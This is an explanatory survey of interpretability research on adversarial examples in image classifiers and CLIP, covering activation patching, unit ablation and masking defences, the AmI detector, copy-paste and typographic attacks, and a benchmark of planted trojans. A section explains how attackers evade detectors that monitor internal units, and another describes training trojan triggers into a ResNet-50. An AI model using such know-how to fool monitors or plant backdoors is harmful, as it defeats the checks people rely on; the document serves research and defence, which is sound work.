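In *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, Rathi and Yu restored single units in GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Their paper is a student report for a Stanford course that was not peer-reviewed, so its figures are at most a first estimate.

They attacked 256 photographs with ten steps of PGD, each towards a random class, which reduced accuracy from 74.2% to zero. They then restored every convolutional unit, one at a time. The best unit for an image recovered about 0.20 of the logit gap on average, while a typical unit recovered almost nothing. In the example they plot, the best unit had a patch effect of 0.208 and the average over all units was 0.002.

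A unit that recovers a fifth of the gap leaves four fifths to the other units, which doesn't support Rathi and Yu's conclusion that an attack's effect is localised to a single unit or a small circuit. Their significance test doesn't support it either, because it compares the best unit's effect with zero. The largest of several thousand effects would be above zero even if the attack acted through all units about equally.

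The best unit also varied widely, with 184 different units across the 256 images. Changing the target class for the same photograph produced 54 different best units, and changing the photograph for the same target produced 87. Removing any one of these units would therefore have defended against few of the attacks.

Nearly all of the best units were in later layers, which Rathi and Yu take to mean that the network processes clean and attacked images similarly at first. But the result fits equally well with an attack that changes many early units slightly, since restoring one unit would leave the other changes in place. Coppola and Lee's experiment on a small CIFAR-10 network also counts against Rathi and Yu's interpretation, because attacked values in just three first-layer channels could be enough to ruin that network's accuracy.

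Rathi and Yu also searched for circuits, or small sets of connected units. Their algorithm starts from the whole network and discards any unit whose patch effect is below 0.1. Most of the resulting circuits had two or three units, the largest had 11, and the average effect was 0.26, only a little more than for the best single unit. The circuits are so small partly because the threshold removes units with small individual effects, even if hundreds of them together account for most of the error. In their best example, the network classified an attacked image of a wooden spoon as an "ox", and restoring one circuit changed the prediction back to "wooden spoon" with 99.8% confidence.

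Wang and colleagues traced the paths that a network uses for a given image and used them to detect adversarial examples. According to Zhang and colleagues, the method finds "critical data routing paths", parts of the network that largely preserve its performance on their own. An unusual path can be a good warning sign, but learning whether it causes the error would require restoring the normal path.

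### Removing the filters an attack relies on

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) looked for the units that attacks depend on in Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier with 17,216 filters before its logits. They removed a filter by fixing its output at its average over a set of validation images. The filter then passes on no information about the current image, but the average signal in the layer is unchanged.

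Removing units one at a time would miss redundant ones, like A and B under the strong attack above. Ghorbani and Zou therefore used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. Imagine building up the network by adding its units in a random order. A unit's Shapley value is

φᵢ = average over all orders of [ V(earlier units plus i) − V(earlier units) ]

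where V measures how a network with only those units performs. For attacks, they set V to the attack's success rate minus the accuracy on clean images, so a high value marks a unit that helps the attack more than it helps ordinary classification.

Suppose an attack succeeds whenever at least one of units A and B is present. Removing either unit alone changes nothing, so one-at-a-time ablation gives both a score of zero for their effect on the attack. The Shapley value instead averages what each unit adds over all the orders in which units can be added. Whichever of A and B comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets a value of 0.5. Calculating exact Shapley values for 17,216 filters is infeasible, so Ghorbani and Zou sampled random orders, skipped the parts where too few filters were left for the network to work, and used most of the computation on filters that might belong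 in the top 100.

Removing the 16 filters with the highest attack-related values cut the success rate of targeted PGD (L∞ budget of 16/255) from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 74% to 67%. A gradient-based ranking required removing 20 filters for the same effect, and clean accuracy fell to 53.2%. The attack-related values had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with values computed for ordinary accuracy, so attacks seem to depend on a partly different set of filters.

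Sixteen filters are less than 0.1% of the network, so the result is good evidence that, for these particular perturbations, a few units were necessary, at least for reaching the chosen class. An attack counted as a success only if the network gave that class, so an attack could fail and the image still be misclassified. However, Ghorbani and Zou report that the network classified a large portion of the images correctly again.

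But PGD had fitted the perturbations to the intact network. Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that the modified network is still vulnerable to a new attack designed with knowledge of the missing filters. The old perturbations needed those filters, but an attacker can find other perturbations that work through the remaining units. Removing the filters did lower the success rate of attacks made on other architectures, by 37% on average, so it may help against an attacker who can't see the network.

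### Why masking helped and pruning did not

Two groups removed sensitive units and got opposite results. Xu and colleagues masked ten of the 2,048 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-152, choosing the units that PGD changed most among those with a clear concept label. They measured accuracy on 1,000 images under PGD attacks of increasing length:

| Masked units | Clean | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
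|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 41.7% | 31.0% | 18.8% | 15.7% |
| Ten at random | 77.0% | 40.5% | 28.7% | 18.3% | 14.3% |
| Ten sensitive and interpretable | 75.9% | 60.1% | 51.5% | 39.7% | 33.6% |

Random masking didn't help, so the benefit depends on which units are masked. With 1,000 images, each figure has a sampling error of about 1.5 points at most, far too little to explain a gap of 18 to 21 points.

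Suri and Evans initially hoped that pruning sensitive units would make networks more robust. When they pruned the 20% of units with the lowest average Δ-values, accuracy fell by 9 points and robustness by 3. No amount of pruning improved robustness while keeping the network useful. But they could prune nearly half of the units, those with high Δ-values, with almost no effect on accuracy or robustness.

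Much of the disagreement arises because the studies use "sensitive" differently. Xu and colleagues chose units whose activations an attack changes, while Suri and Evans chose units that could easily flip the decision. A low Δ usually comes from a large difference between a unit's weights to two classes, and such a unit also helps tell those classes apart on clean images. Removing it can make the other units more sensitive. If the margin is 2 and a unit contributes 0.5 of it, pruning that unit reduces the margin to 1.5, and the Δ-values of all the other last-layer units for the same rival class shrink by a quarter.

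The studies also differ in the number of units and the networks involved. Ten units are 0.5% of the layer in Xu and colleagues' network, whereas 20% of the last-layer features in Suri and Evans's VGG-19 would be about 100. The 3-point loss of robustness can hardly come from a standard model, because PGD already succeeded on at least 97.8% of the images in that setting, leaving less than 3 points to lose. It probably comes from an adversarially trained model, which may use its units differently from the standard ResNet-152.

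Zhang and colleagues turned sensitive units down rather than removing them. In a VGG-16, they took the 10% of units with the largest activation change and multiplied their outputs by a factor β. At β = 0.95, the network was more robust than a control network with the same number of less sensitive units turned down, and equally accurate on clean images. With further reductions, its clean accuracy fell quickly and collapsed at about β = 0.7, and its robustness fell below the control's. Turning sensitive units down slightly may therefore help even if removing the same units hurts.

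The control in that experiment isn't ideal, because Zhang and colleagues' measure favours units with large activations. Multiplying their activations by 0.7 removes far more of the network's activity than doing the same to units with small activations. Control units with similar activations would make a fairer comparison.

Xu and colleagues rightly call their result preliminary. Accuracy was still falling when the attack ended. Between 50 and 100 steps, it dropped by another 6.1 points with the ten units masked and by 3.1 without the mask. The masked network's accuracy after 100 steps (33.6%) is close to the unmasked network's after 20 (31.0%). Masking might therefore mainly slow the attack, so that an attacker needs five times as many steps to do about the same damage. Testing this would require continuing the attack until accuracy levelled off.

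The attack also seems to have been weak. Even after 100 steps, it left an undefended network with 15.7% accuracy, while Suri and Evans's PGD, with 100 steps and 20 restarts, succeeded on 99.9% of images against an undefended ResNet-50. Xu and colleagues don't say whether PGD computed its gradients through the masked network. If it used the intact network instead, the attack wasn't designed for the masked network, and the results would have the same limitation as Ghorbani and Zou's. Xu and colleagues also propose masking units whose labels relate to the target class, but a defender doesn't know the target class in advance.

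### Training that makes units less sensitive

Since pruning failed, Suri and Evans changed the training instead. Maximising the Δ-values directly gave them networks with huge logits or tiny weights, so they added two simpler penalties to the loss, both of which discourage the network from relying too heavily on any one unit in its last layer. The first penalises units whose weight to the true class differs greatly from their weights to the other classes. The second penalises units that contribute an unusually large share of the true class's lead over a rival.

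The resulting CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 92.9%, almost the same as the standard model's, but PGD alone overstated its robustness. L∞ PGD succeeded on 49.5% of images, slightly fewer than the 50.7% for the model adversarially trained against L∞ perturbations, whereas the 16-unit attack succeeded on 66.9% and 47.9% respectively. A model is no more robust than the strongest attack against it allows, so the two models should be compared by the higher success rate for each, 66.9% and 50.7%. Even 66.9% is only a lower limit on how often the strongest possible attack would succeed. Under L2 attacks, the two methods differed less on the resulting model, with PGD succeeding on 40.8% of images and the 16-unit attack on 45.5%.

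A possible explanation is gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients unreliable for finding adversarial examples without removing the examples. PGD follows the gradient of the classification loss. The 16-unit attack uses a different loss, so it may succeed where PGD gets stuck. Suri and Evans also found that adversarial examples made for a standard model often fooled the new model, and they suspect the two have similar decision boundaries. This would also be surprising if PGD failed because there were few adversarial examples to find.

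Zhang and colleagues added a penalty on activation change to adversarial training. They minimised

adversarial training loss + λ · Σ (average change in each sensitive unit's activation)

where the sum runs over the most sensitive 10% of units in chosen layers. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, they used the last six convolutional layers and λ = 5. The accuracies were:

| Training | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Carlini-Wagner | NAttack |
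|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 85.1% | 37.4% | 13.4% | 42.6% |
| Adversarial, random 10% of units stabilised | 83.5% | 35.5% | 13.8% | 43.3% |
| Adversarial, all units stabilised | 85.2% | 37.9% | 14.3% | 43.4% |
| Adversarial, sensitive 10% stabilised | 86.0% | 39.6% | 15.3% | 44.5% |

The choice of units matters, since stabilising random units lowered accuracy under PGD and stabilising all units hardly changed it. But the gain from stabilising the sensitive units was small, at 2.2 points under PGD and 1.6 points on 200 ImageNet classes (from 11.4% to 13.0%). Most of the robustness comes from the adversarial training that both methods share.

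NAttack uses only the model's outputs, so gradient masking would not hinder it. It did less damage than PGD to all of the adversarially trained versions. This is some evidence against gradient masking, because a model with masked gradients often does worse against such an attack than against PGD. But Zhang and colleagues never ran PGD for more than ten steps, the number they also used in training. Xu and colleagues' masked network lost 26.5 points between 10 and 100 steps, so a 2-point advantage at ten steps is weak evidence of how the two training methods would compare under a longer attack.

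### Rescaling channels

Some defences turn channels up or down during each run. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) observed that attacked images produce higher activations than clean images and activate the channels more uniformly. They found that adversarial training corrects the higher activations but not the uniformity. They therefore trained networks to suppress the activations that attacks produce, and report that this makes existing defences more robust.

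The uniform activation across channels is also evidence about whether a few units cause the error. An attack that raised only a handful of channels would make the pattern less uniform. If attacks instead activate many channels that are barely active on clean images, the error may come from many small contributions, and a defence would have to suppress a large part of the layer.

In *CIFS* (2021), Yan and colleagues multiply each channel in certain layers by a non-negative factor that depends on the channel's relevance to the prediction. They report gains on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. *Improving robustness of convolutional neural networks using element-wise activation scaling* (2023) replaces the single factor per channel with finer-grained scaling within each channel.

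Rescaling channels by their relevance to a prediction is risky when the prediction may be wrong. If an attack makes "bedroom" the leading class before the factors are computed, the most relevant channels will be those for beds and sofas, and rescaling could strengthen the error. The factors also depend on the image, so an attacker who knows about them can choose a perturbation that changes them too. A fair test therefore has to attack the whole network, including the rescaling. Testing the rescaled network on adversarial examples made for the original would mostly measure how specific those examples were to the original.

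### AmI, a detector built on interpretable units

A defender can also leave the network as it is and monitor its units for signs of an attack. Tao and colleagues proposed this for face recognition in 2018 with AmI ("Attacks meet Interpretability"). They assumed that a correct identification should depend on features people can understand, such as eyes, noses and mouths.

AmI first looks for "witness" units, which are closely tied to these features. It then builds a copy of the network with the witnesses strengthened and other units weakened. AmI accepts an image if the original and the copy identify the same person, and otherwise flags it as adversarial. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025) gives AmI's reported detection rates as 85% to 98%, depending on the attack.

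*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) found that AmI is not robust. Its detection rate fell to 0% on untargeted attacks, even when the attack was not adapted to evade AmI.

*Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) disputed this, arguing that AmI still works against Carlini's attack with a different setting, and that Carlini had counted only the images AmI missed. Ma and Ye made the same case in more detail. The setting in question, β, controls how much AmI strengthens the witnesses:

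v′ = 1.15 · v + (1 − e^(−(v − min) / (β·σ))) · v

Here v is a witness unit's activation, and min and σ are the minimum and standard deviation of the witness activations. When v is three standard deviations above the minimum, the default β of 60 multiplies it by 1.20, while a β of 5 multiplies it by 1.60.

Ma and Ye couldn't reproduce the published results with the default β. They detected only 19% of one kind of patch attack and 40% of another, compared with the reported 97% and 98%. They matched the published figures exactly after tuning β separately for each type of attack, to values between 8 and 19. A defender can't do this because it requires knowing which attack is coming.

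For Carlini-Wagner attacks, they lowered β to 5 and report that AmI then detected everything. Their counts suggest a less flattering explanation:

| Original network | Strengthened copy | AmI | β = 60 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | accepts | 4,241 | 437 |
| right | wrong | flags | 10 | 4,948 |
| wrong | right | flags | 4 | 0 |
| wrong | same wrong answer | accepts | 3 | 0 |
| wrong | different wrong answer | flags | 6 | 1,320 |

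At β = 5, AmI flagged all 1,320 images that fooled the original network, but it also flagged 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 images that the network got right. Those 5,385 images came from failed attacks, so the rate on untouched photographs could be different. The strengthened copy identified only 437 (6.5%) of the 6,705 faces correctly. A copy that picked faces at random would also disagree with the original almost every time and flag nearly every attack. The perfect detection rate therefore doesn't show that the witness units carry information about attacks.

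The two columns aren't comparable either. Changing β doesn't affect the original network, but it misclassified only 13 of the 4,264 images in the default run and 1,320 of the 6,705 in the other. If the images were the same, the default run must have left out nearly all the real adversarial examples.

The objection that Carlini counted only missed images has some statistical merit, because a detection rate needs a known total. It matters less for security, because an attacker can choose which images to submit and will pick the ones that AmI accepts. Ma and Ye also tested the lower β on images from Carlini's method, which used the default β. That test measures how well the old attack works on a changed detector, but an attacker who knew the new setting could take it into account.

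Ma and Ye found that results varied across operating systems and software frameworks, although they list only three or four images counted as adversarial in each environment. In some cases, the original network gave different answers, so an image that fooled it on one system was not an adversarial example on another.

### Why attackers can get past a monitor

AmI has its own defects, but all detectors that monitor units share a weakness, because the activations they monitor depend on the same pixels as the answer. To evade such a detector, an attacker must change the answer while keeping the monitored units within their normal range. The detector only helps if no perturbation within the attacker's budget can do both.

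There is often a lot of room for an attack to fool the classifier while keeping its activations normal. A detector that checked only whether one layer's activations looked normal for the class "dog" would probably have accepted the images that Sabour and colleagues made to imitate a dog's activations in that layer. Dong and colleagues could often identify attacked images by their unusual activations, but the attack they used was not designed to keep activations normal.

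The same caution applies to SAEgis. Testing its SAE features on a newer attack was a harder test than reusing the old one, but transfer between attacks doesn't establish resistance to an attacker who knows which features the detector reads. Such an attacker might still fail if the features were so closely linked to the error that keeping them normal also kept the answer right. Patching could test that link directly by returning the monitored features to their clean values on an attacked image and checking whether this restores the right answer.

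## Building visible attacks from unit explanations

A researcher can also test an explanation of a unit by using it to fool the network. If a unit in a scene classifier responds to igloos, and its activation raises the score for "clean room", then pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor should push the answer towards "clean room". Unlike a faint perturbation, this copy-paste attack is visible. The attacker picks the object (or the written word, in the typographic attacks on CLIP) from an explanation, so a successful attack is evidence for that explanation. The evidence is stronger the less likely the attack would be to succeed if the explanation were wrong.

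### Patches chosen from an activation atlas

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, found such objects by drawing a map of what Inception-V1 represents. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through the network and recorded one layer's activations at a random position in each. They arranged the million lists of activations in two dimensions, with similar lists close together, and laid a grid over them. Then they averaged the activations in each cell and used feature visualisation to generate a picture of each average. The units in this atlas are therefore directions in activation space, which Carter and colleagues preferred to single neurons because the network rarely uses a neuron in isolation.

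To find out which classes a cell favours, they estimated its effect on each logit as

effect on a class ≈ h · ∇ₕ logit

where h is the list of activations and the gradient shows how quickly the logit rises with each of them. They could then look for cells that favour one class over a similar one. One cell that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" looked like the red stitching on a baseball, and the class it favoured most was "baseball". They concluded that the network uses the same detector for the stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the top class changed to "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

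They also pasted noodles into a photograph of a frying pan to make the model classify it as a "wok". This lowered the original class's score less than the other patches had. The atlas had suggested that the effect would be weaker, because its noodle cells favoured "wok" less strongly.

In a larger test, Carter and colleagues tried sets of ten patches on 1,000 training images. The patches produced the intended class in about two out of five images, or half when they could choose the best corner and size for each image. They also tried patches of random noise, to check whether the objects worked merely by covering up evidence for the original class. Because a noise patch isn't an object, pasting in a tennis ball or a baseball with blue stitching would better test whether the red stitching matters.

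Carter and colleagues tested only one network and found that many comparisons between classes yielded no useful patch. They also point out that patches optimised by computer are far more effective.

### Formulas of concepts

The atlas relies on a person to recognise what a generated picture shows. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, instead searched automatically for a written description of each unit. They extended network dissection by joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 scene classifier, using 1,105 annotated scenes, objects, parts and colours. The search works as follows:

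1. Score every concept by its IoU with the unit's active region (the top 0.5% of positions) and keep the best ten.
2. Extend each of these with another concept, using AND, OR or NOT, and score the resulting formulas.
3. Keep the ten best formulas and repeat, up to a maximum length of ten concepts.

Suppose a unit is active at 10,000 positions and water covers 40,000, with 7,000 positions in both. The IoU for "water" is then 7,000 / 43,000, or 0.16. If 25,000 of the water positions are blue but only 500 of those are active, then "water AND NOT blue" covers 15,000 positions, of which 6,500 are active. Its IoU is 6,500 / 18,500, or 0.35. In the real network, dissection had labelled unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts raised the IoU to 0.17 and showed that the unit responds to sports fields in general, except football fields.

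The mean IoU over all units rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten, and longer formulas added little. Some increase was inevitable because the search can keep a shorter formula whenever the longer ones score worse. Each added concept also gives the search another chance to fit coincidences in the images it uses. A successful attack on a new image therefore provides a useful check on a formula that a higher IoU can't.

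Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 units by hand. They judged 31% to be polysemantic, such as one that responded to bookcases and fire stations. Of the other 88, 50 had formulas made of related words, and ten responded to a narrower version of a concept, such as water that isn't blue. The remaining 28 had formulas that looked arbitrary, although their images had something in common. One had the formula "cradle OR bus OR fire escape", and its images showed that it responded to vertical rails, which the vocabulary had no term for. A formula alone therefore can't show whether a unit is polysemantic or responds to one thing the vocabulary can't express.

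Why a unit responds to both cradles and fire escapes hardly matters to an attacker, because the shared response lets a cradle count as evidence for a fire escape.

### Blue water and an igloo

The layer that Mu and Andreas studied feeds directly into the class scores, so each unit has a fixed weight for each class. For several classes, they listed the units with the largest weights and looked for formulas containing a concept that seemed out of place for the class. They then altered a photograph by hand to activate or suppress such a unit.

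One of the main units for "swimming hole" responded to water that isn't blue. When Mu and Andreas turned the water in a swimming hole blue, the ResNet-18's prediction changed to "grotto". The same happened in several of the other networks they tried (an AlexNet, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-161 trained on the same scenes). One of the main units for "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the ResNet-18's prediction to "clean room", but this didn't work on the other networks. Mu and Andreas take the swimming hole result as a sign of bias in the training data and the igloo result as a quirk of one model.

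The igloo example is better evidence for an explanation of an individual unit than the blue water example. If four separately trained networks make the same mistake about blue water, someone who had only looked at the training photographs might have predicted it. Nothing in the photographs would suggest that an igloo makes one network, but not the others, mistake a corridor for a clean room. The igloo prediction was also more specific. The formula for the water unit implies that blue water should lower the score for "swimming hole", but it gives no reason to expect "grotto", while the igloo unit pointed to one class out of 365.

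The new answer doesn't prove that the igloo acted through that unit, because other units may respond to igloos too. Activation patching could settle this by restoring the unit's map from the original corridor. Mu and Andreas warn against treating such explanations as causal proof.

Further tests varied the size and position of the pasted objects. If the object was too small, the model usually still predicted the original class. The igloo worked quite reliably at other sizes and positions, but a cradle pasted into a street to produce "fire escape" was less reliable. Washing machines on a forest path, meant to produce "viaduct", sometimes produced "aqueduct" instead.

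The effect of size fits the explanation because this network averages each unit's activation map before computing the class scores. An igloo that activates a quarter as many positions adds about a quarter as much to the unit's average. Position doesn't directly affect the average, but moving the igloo can change which parts of the original scene it covers and what surrounds it.

### "Nobody" in a sentence pair

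Mu and Andreas applied the same method to natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Their concepts were the parts of speech and the 2,000 most common words, each marked by which sentence it appears in, and the degree of overlap between the sentences.

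Unit 39 responded mainly to hypotheses containing the word "nobody". Its weights were 0.047 for contradiction, −0.053 for neutral and −0.117 for entailment, so increasing its activation by 10 raises the contradiction score by 1.0 relative to neutral and by 1.64 relative to entailment. Mu and Andreas took the premise "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen", which entails "The ladies are cooking", and changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". The correct answer is now "neutral", since someone else may be cooking too, but the model answered "contradiction".

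In another example, they used the explanation to predict that the model would fail to change its answer when it should. A unit that favours contradiction responded to "sitting" in the hypothesis. The premise described a woman holding golf balls while reaching into a golf hole, and the hypothesis had her sitting down, which is a contradiction. With the part about reaching deleted, she might well be sitting, but the model still answered "contradiction".

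Like the blue water error, the "nobody" error was predictable from the data. Earlier researchers had found that "nobody" is one of the words most strongly associated with contradiction in this dataset. The unit's explanation also shows where the model represents this shortcut.

Mu and Andreas also tested whether models perform better when units with better explanations are active. For each unit, they compared the IoU of its formula with the whole model's accuracy on the inputs that activated the unit. Higher IoU correlated with higher accuracy in the scene classifier (r = 0.31) but with lower accuracy in the language model (r = −0.60).

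They attribute the reversal to how each vocabulary relates to its task. Houses, beds and water help identify a scene, so a unit that matches one of them is probably doing something sensible. But simple rules about words can't settle whether one sentence follows from another, so a unit that such a rule describes well is probably relying on a shortcut. The most explainable units in the language model were therefore good targets for an attack.

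These correlations depend on the inputs as much as on the units. A unit that detects pool tables is active on pictures of pool halls, which may be easy to classify even without the unit. Ablating each unit, as Bau and colleagues did, would separate its contribution from the difficulty of the images.

### Searching for objects automatically

Designing attacks by hand is slow, so Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, used an optimiser to suggest objects. They adjusted the internal activations of BigGAN, a network that generates images, until it produced a patch that made a ResNet-50 choose a given wrong class. They minimised

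average of Loss(image with patch, target class) + penalty(patch)

where the average covers many source images, positions and transformations of the patch, and the penalty discourages fine-grained noise. The resulting patches often contained recognisable things. One that turned bees into flies showed coloured balls.

A patch that looks like coloured balls could still work through some pattern that people overlook, so Casper and colleagues replaced it with a natural object, a traffic light. Pasting the traffic light into a photograph changed the network's classification from "bee", with 55% confidence, to "fly", with 97% confidence.

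They selected these examples heavily. For nearly every attack, they tried up to ten natural patches and showed the six images out of 50 on which the patch most raised the model's confidence in the target class. The six images could look much the same whether the attack worked on only those six or on all 50. Trying several patches also weakens the evidence. If an arbitrary object had a 2% chance of producing the target class, at least one of ten would do so 18% of the time.

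In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) automated the remaining steps with a method called SNAFUE. It generates synthetic patches for a source class and a target class, then compares the patches' activations in the network's second-to-last layer with those of 265,457 natural images. It selects the 300 images with the highest cosine similarity, leaving out any for which the target is among the network's ten most likely classes. It then pastes the 300 into photographs of the source class and keeps the ten that raise the target's probability most.

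SNAFUE found working patches for all nine ImageNet copy-paste attacks known from earlier studies, including three by Carter and colleagues. The researchers then ran it on a ResNet-18 for 5,000 pairs of similar classes and 100 pairs of dissimilar ones, in which the source was an item of clothing and the target a traffic object such as a fire engine. They counted how many patches worked on at least half of the source images:

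| Patches | Number that worked | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Similar classes, all patches | 3,451 of 50,000 | 6.9% |
| Similar classes, best patch for each pair | 963 of 5,000 | 19.3% |
| Dissimilar classes, all patches | 1 of 1,000 | 0.1% |

As a control, they cut patches from the middle of photographs of the target class and screened them in the same way. These patches worked 10.4% of the time, compared with 6.9% for SNAFUE's. However, SNAFUE had the harder task because it excluded images that the network already associated with the target. Its successes are also more informative. For example, it found that pasting a cat onto an envelope can make the network answer "carton", which reveals more than getting the same answer by pasting on part of a carton.

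Casper and colleagues also report that for all but one of the 5,000 similar pairs, at least one patch fooled the network on at least one image. This is an easy test to pass, since each pair had ten patches and 50 images, giving 500 chances to succeed.

For the dissimilar classes, the synthetic patches usually worked on more than half of the images, but their closest natural matches almost never did. This may be partly because cosine similarity compares the pattern of activations and ignores their size, so a natural image can match a synthetic patch closely while activating the same units much more weakly. The synthetic patches may also rely on combinations of activations that no natural image in the collection produces.

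A patch can succeed without showing which of its properties is responsible. Some patches that made a network classify one breed of dog as another shared brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and Casper and colleagues couldn't tell which of these mattered. SNAFUE also got hippopotamuses classified as "Indian elephants" by using pictures of African elephants, which the filter had failed to remove.

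Neither the bee attack nor SNAFUE starts from an explanation of a unit. The bee attack confirms a claim about the whole network, that it classifies a bee with something like coloured balls as a fly, and SNAFUE matches the activations of an entire layer. Both methods are good at finding errors, but their success is not evidence that any single unit causes those errors.

### Images generated from the effects of CLIP neurons

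Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, also started from individual neurons but automated the search. In Mu and Andreas's classifier, a unit's weights show which classes it favours, but most neurons in CLIP's image encoder lie further from the output. Gandelsman and colleagues measured what they call a neuron's second-order effect, which passes through later attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between patches) and from there directly to the output. They chose this measure because they found that neither a neuron's direct effect on the output nor its overall contribution captures its function.

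For each neuron, this effect was significant on fewer than 2% of images, and a single direction in CLIP's shared image-text space could approximate it. Gandelsman and colleagues described each direction as a sum of a few words or phrases, which often named unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars.

CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with written class names in the same space, so a neuron's direction in that space also shows which class names it favours. An attacker can then look for a concept that activates the neuron but is unrelated to the class the neuron favours. Gandelsman and colleagues used such concepts to mass-produce adversarial images with an image generator. Mu and Andreas had already exploited polysemantic units by hand, and this method does so on a much larger scale. The generator creates the whole scene, so these images are not slightly perturbed versions of a clean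 original.

### Finding faults that researchers had planted

Successful attacks show that a tool can find some errors, but not how many it misses. To measure this, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 errors, known as trojans, in a ResNet-50. They trained the network to give a chosen wrong answer whenever a certain trigger was present. For example, a smiley-face patch made it answer "bullfrog", and a fork made it answer "cicada". Four of the triggers were patches, four were styles of the whole picture and four were natural objects.

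Nine methods, including robust feature-level adversaries and SNAFUE, then generated pictures of possible triggers. For each method, 100 people looked at the pictures and tried to pick the real trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The feature-level adversaries and SNAFUE were among the best methods, but no single method helped people succeed more than half the time, and none worked for the style triggers. Showing people the pictures from all nine methods gave the best results, though not by a statistically significant margin.

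Two of the methods generated pictures of neurons in the second-to-last layer, and these did worse than pictures of the output neuron for the target class. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network probably recognises a trigger through several neurons together, and that looking at many neurons reveals distracting features largely unrelated to the trigger.

The way they chose the neurons may also have contributed. They ran ordinary validation images through the network, doubled each neuron's activation in turn, and kept the ten neurons that raised the target class's score most. A neuron that responded only to the smiley face would be inactive on nearly all of these images, so doubling its activation would have no effect. The method would therefore tend to select neurons that respond to actual bullfrogs. The pictures are another reason for doubt, since Geirhos and colleagues found that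 visualisations and natural images take different paths through a network.

Choosing neurons by dissection wouldn't avoid the problem, because dissection can only label a neuron with a concept that appears in the annotated images. Mu and Andreas could use the igloo only because someone had included igloos in the vocabulary.

The benchmark has only 12 faults, and results may depend on which wrong options people were offered. Casper and colleagues think planted faults may be much easier to find than natural ones, because the training that plants them tends to create a strong link between trigger and answer. If so, success rates below 50% may overstate how useful these tools would be on an ordinary network.

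### Pasted objects and faint perturbations

A copy-paste attack changes the image far more than a typical perturbation does. SNAFUE's patches were 100 by 100 pixels in 256-by-256 images, so each replaced 30,000 pixel values, about 15% of the image. If those values change by 0.3 on average (on a scale from 0 to 1), the change has an L2 size of at least 52. Shifting every value in the image by 8/255 gives an L2 size of 14.

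The two kinds of attack also give the units different input. A pasted igloo is exactly what the igloo unit's label describes, and the error arises because the network treats igloos as evidence for a clean room. The bird unit that Dong and colleagues studied fired on attacked images that contained no bird. A copy-paste attack can confirm that a unit's label holds for ordinary objects in unusual places, but it can't show what the unit does when the object is absent.

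Some of the wrong answers are also debatable. When a photograph contains both a whale and a large baseball, a classifier that must name one thing can reasonably choose either. Casper and colleagues pasted a bee into a picture of a traffic light, and the classifier then labeled it a "fly". They similarly don't claim that this example is necessarily adversarial.

The same unit could still contribute to both kinds of error. One could test this by using PGD to find a faint perturbation that changes the prediction from "corridor" to "clean room", then measuring how much of the shift in the logits comes from the igloo unit. Some increase in the unit's activation would be unsurprising, given the attack's goal. A large share of the shift would link the two errors, especially if restoring the unit's original activation also returned the prediction to "corridor". If the share were small, the perturbation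 would be working mainly through other units, even though the explanation of the igloo unit had correctly predicted the effect of a real igloo.

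## Text-reading units and written-word attacks on CLIP

In a copy-paste attack on CLIP, the model that maps images and text into a shared space, writing an object's name on a picture can have the same effect as pasting in the object. These typographic attacks are the clearest case of an error that researchers have traced to particular parts of a network. Removing parts that read text restored many of the correct answers.

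### How a word can stand in for an object

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into lists of numbers of the same length. Training on images and their captions teaches the encoders to give matching pairs a high cosine similarity. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each possible class, such as "A photo of a tabby cat", and CLIP picks the caption most similar to the photograph. Recognizing written words helps the image encoder during training, because the caption of a book cover or a shop front often repeats words in the picture.

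In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons in CLIP that respond to the same concept in photographs, drawings and writing. One neuron responded to pictures of Spider-Man and to the word "spider". Another responded to piggy banks and dollar signs. The Decoder reports that adding several dollar signs to a picture of a poodle activated this neuron, and CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank. In the best-known example, CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when the apple had a handwritten paper label reading "iPod".

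A neuron that responds to both a symbol and an object could make the poodle attack work as follows:

1. On ordinary images, the neuron's activation is good evidence for a caption about money, so training gives it output weights that move the image's list of numbers towards such captions.
2. The dollar signs activate the neuron, although the picture contains no piggy bank.
3. Its activation alone doesn't tell the later layers whether an object or a symbol caused it. Other neurons may carry that information, but too weakly to cancel the effect.
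4. The image becomes more similar to "piggy bank" than to "poodle", and the answer changes.

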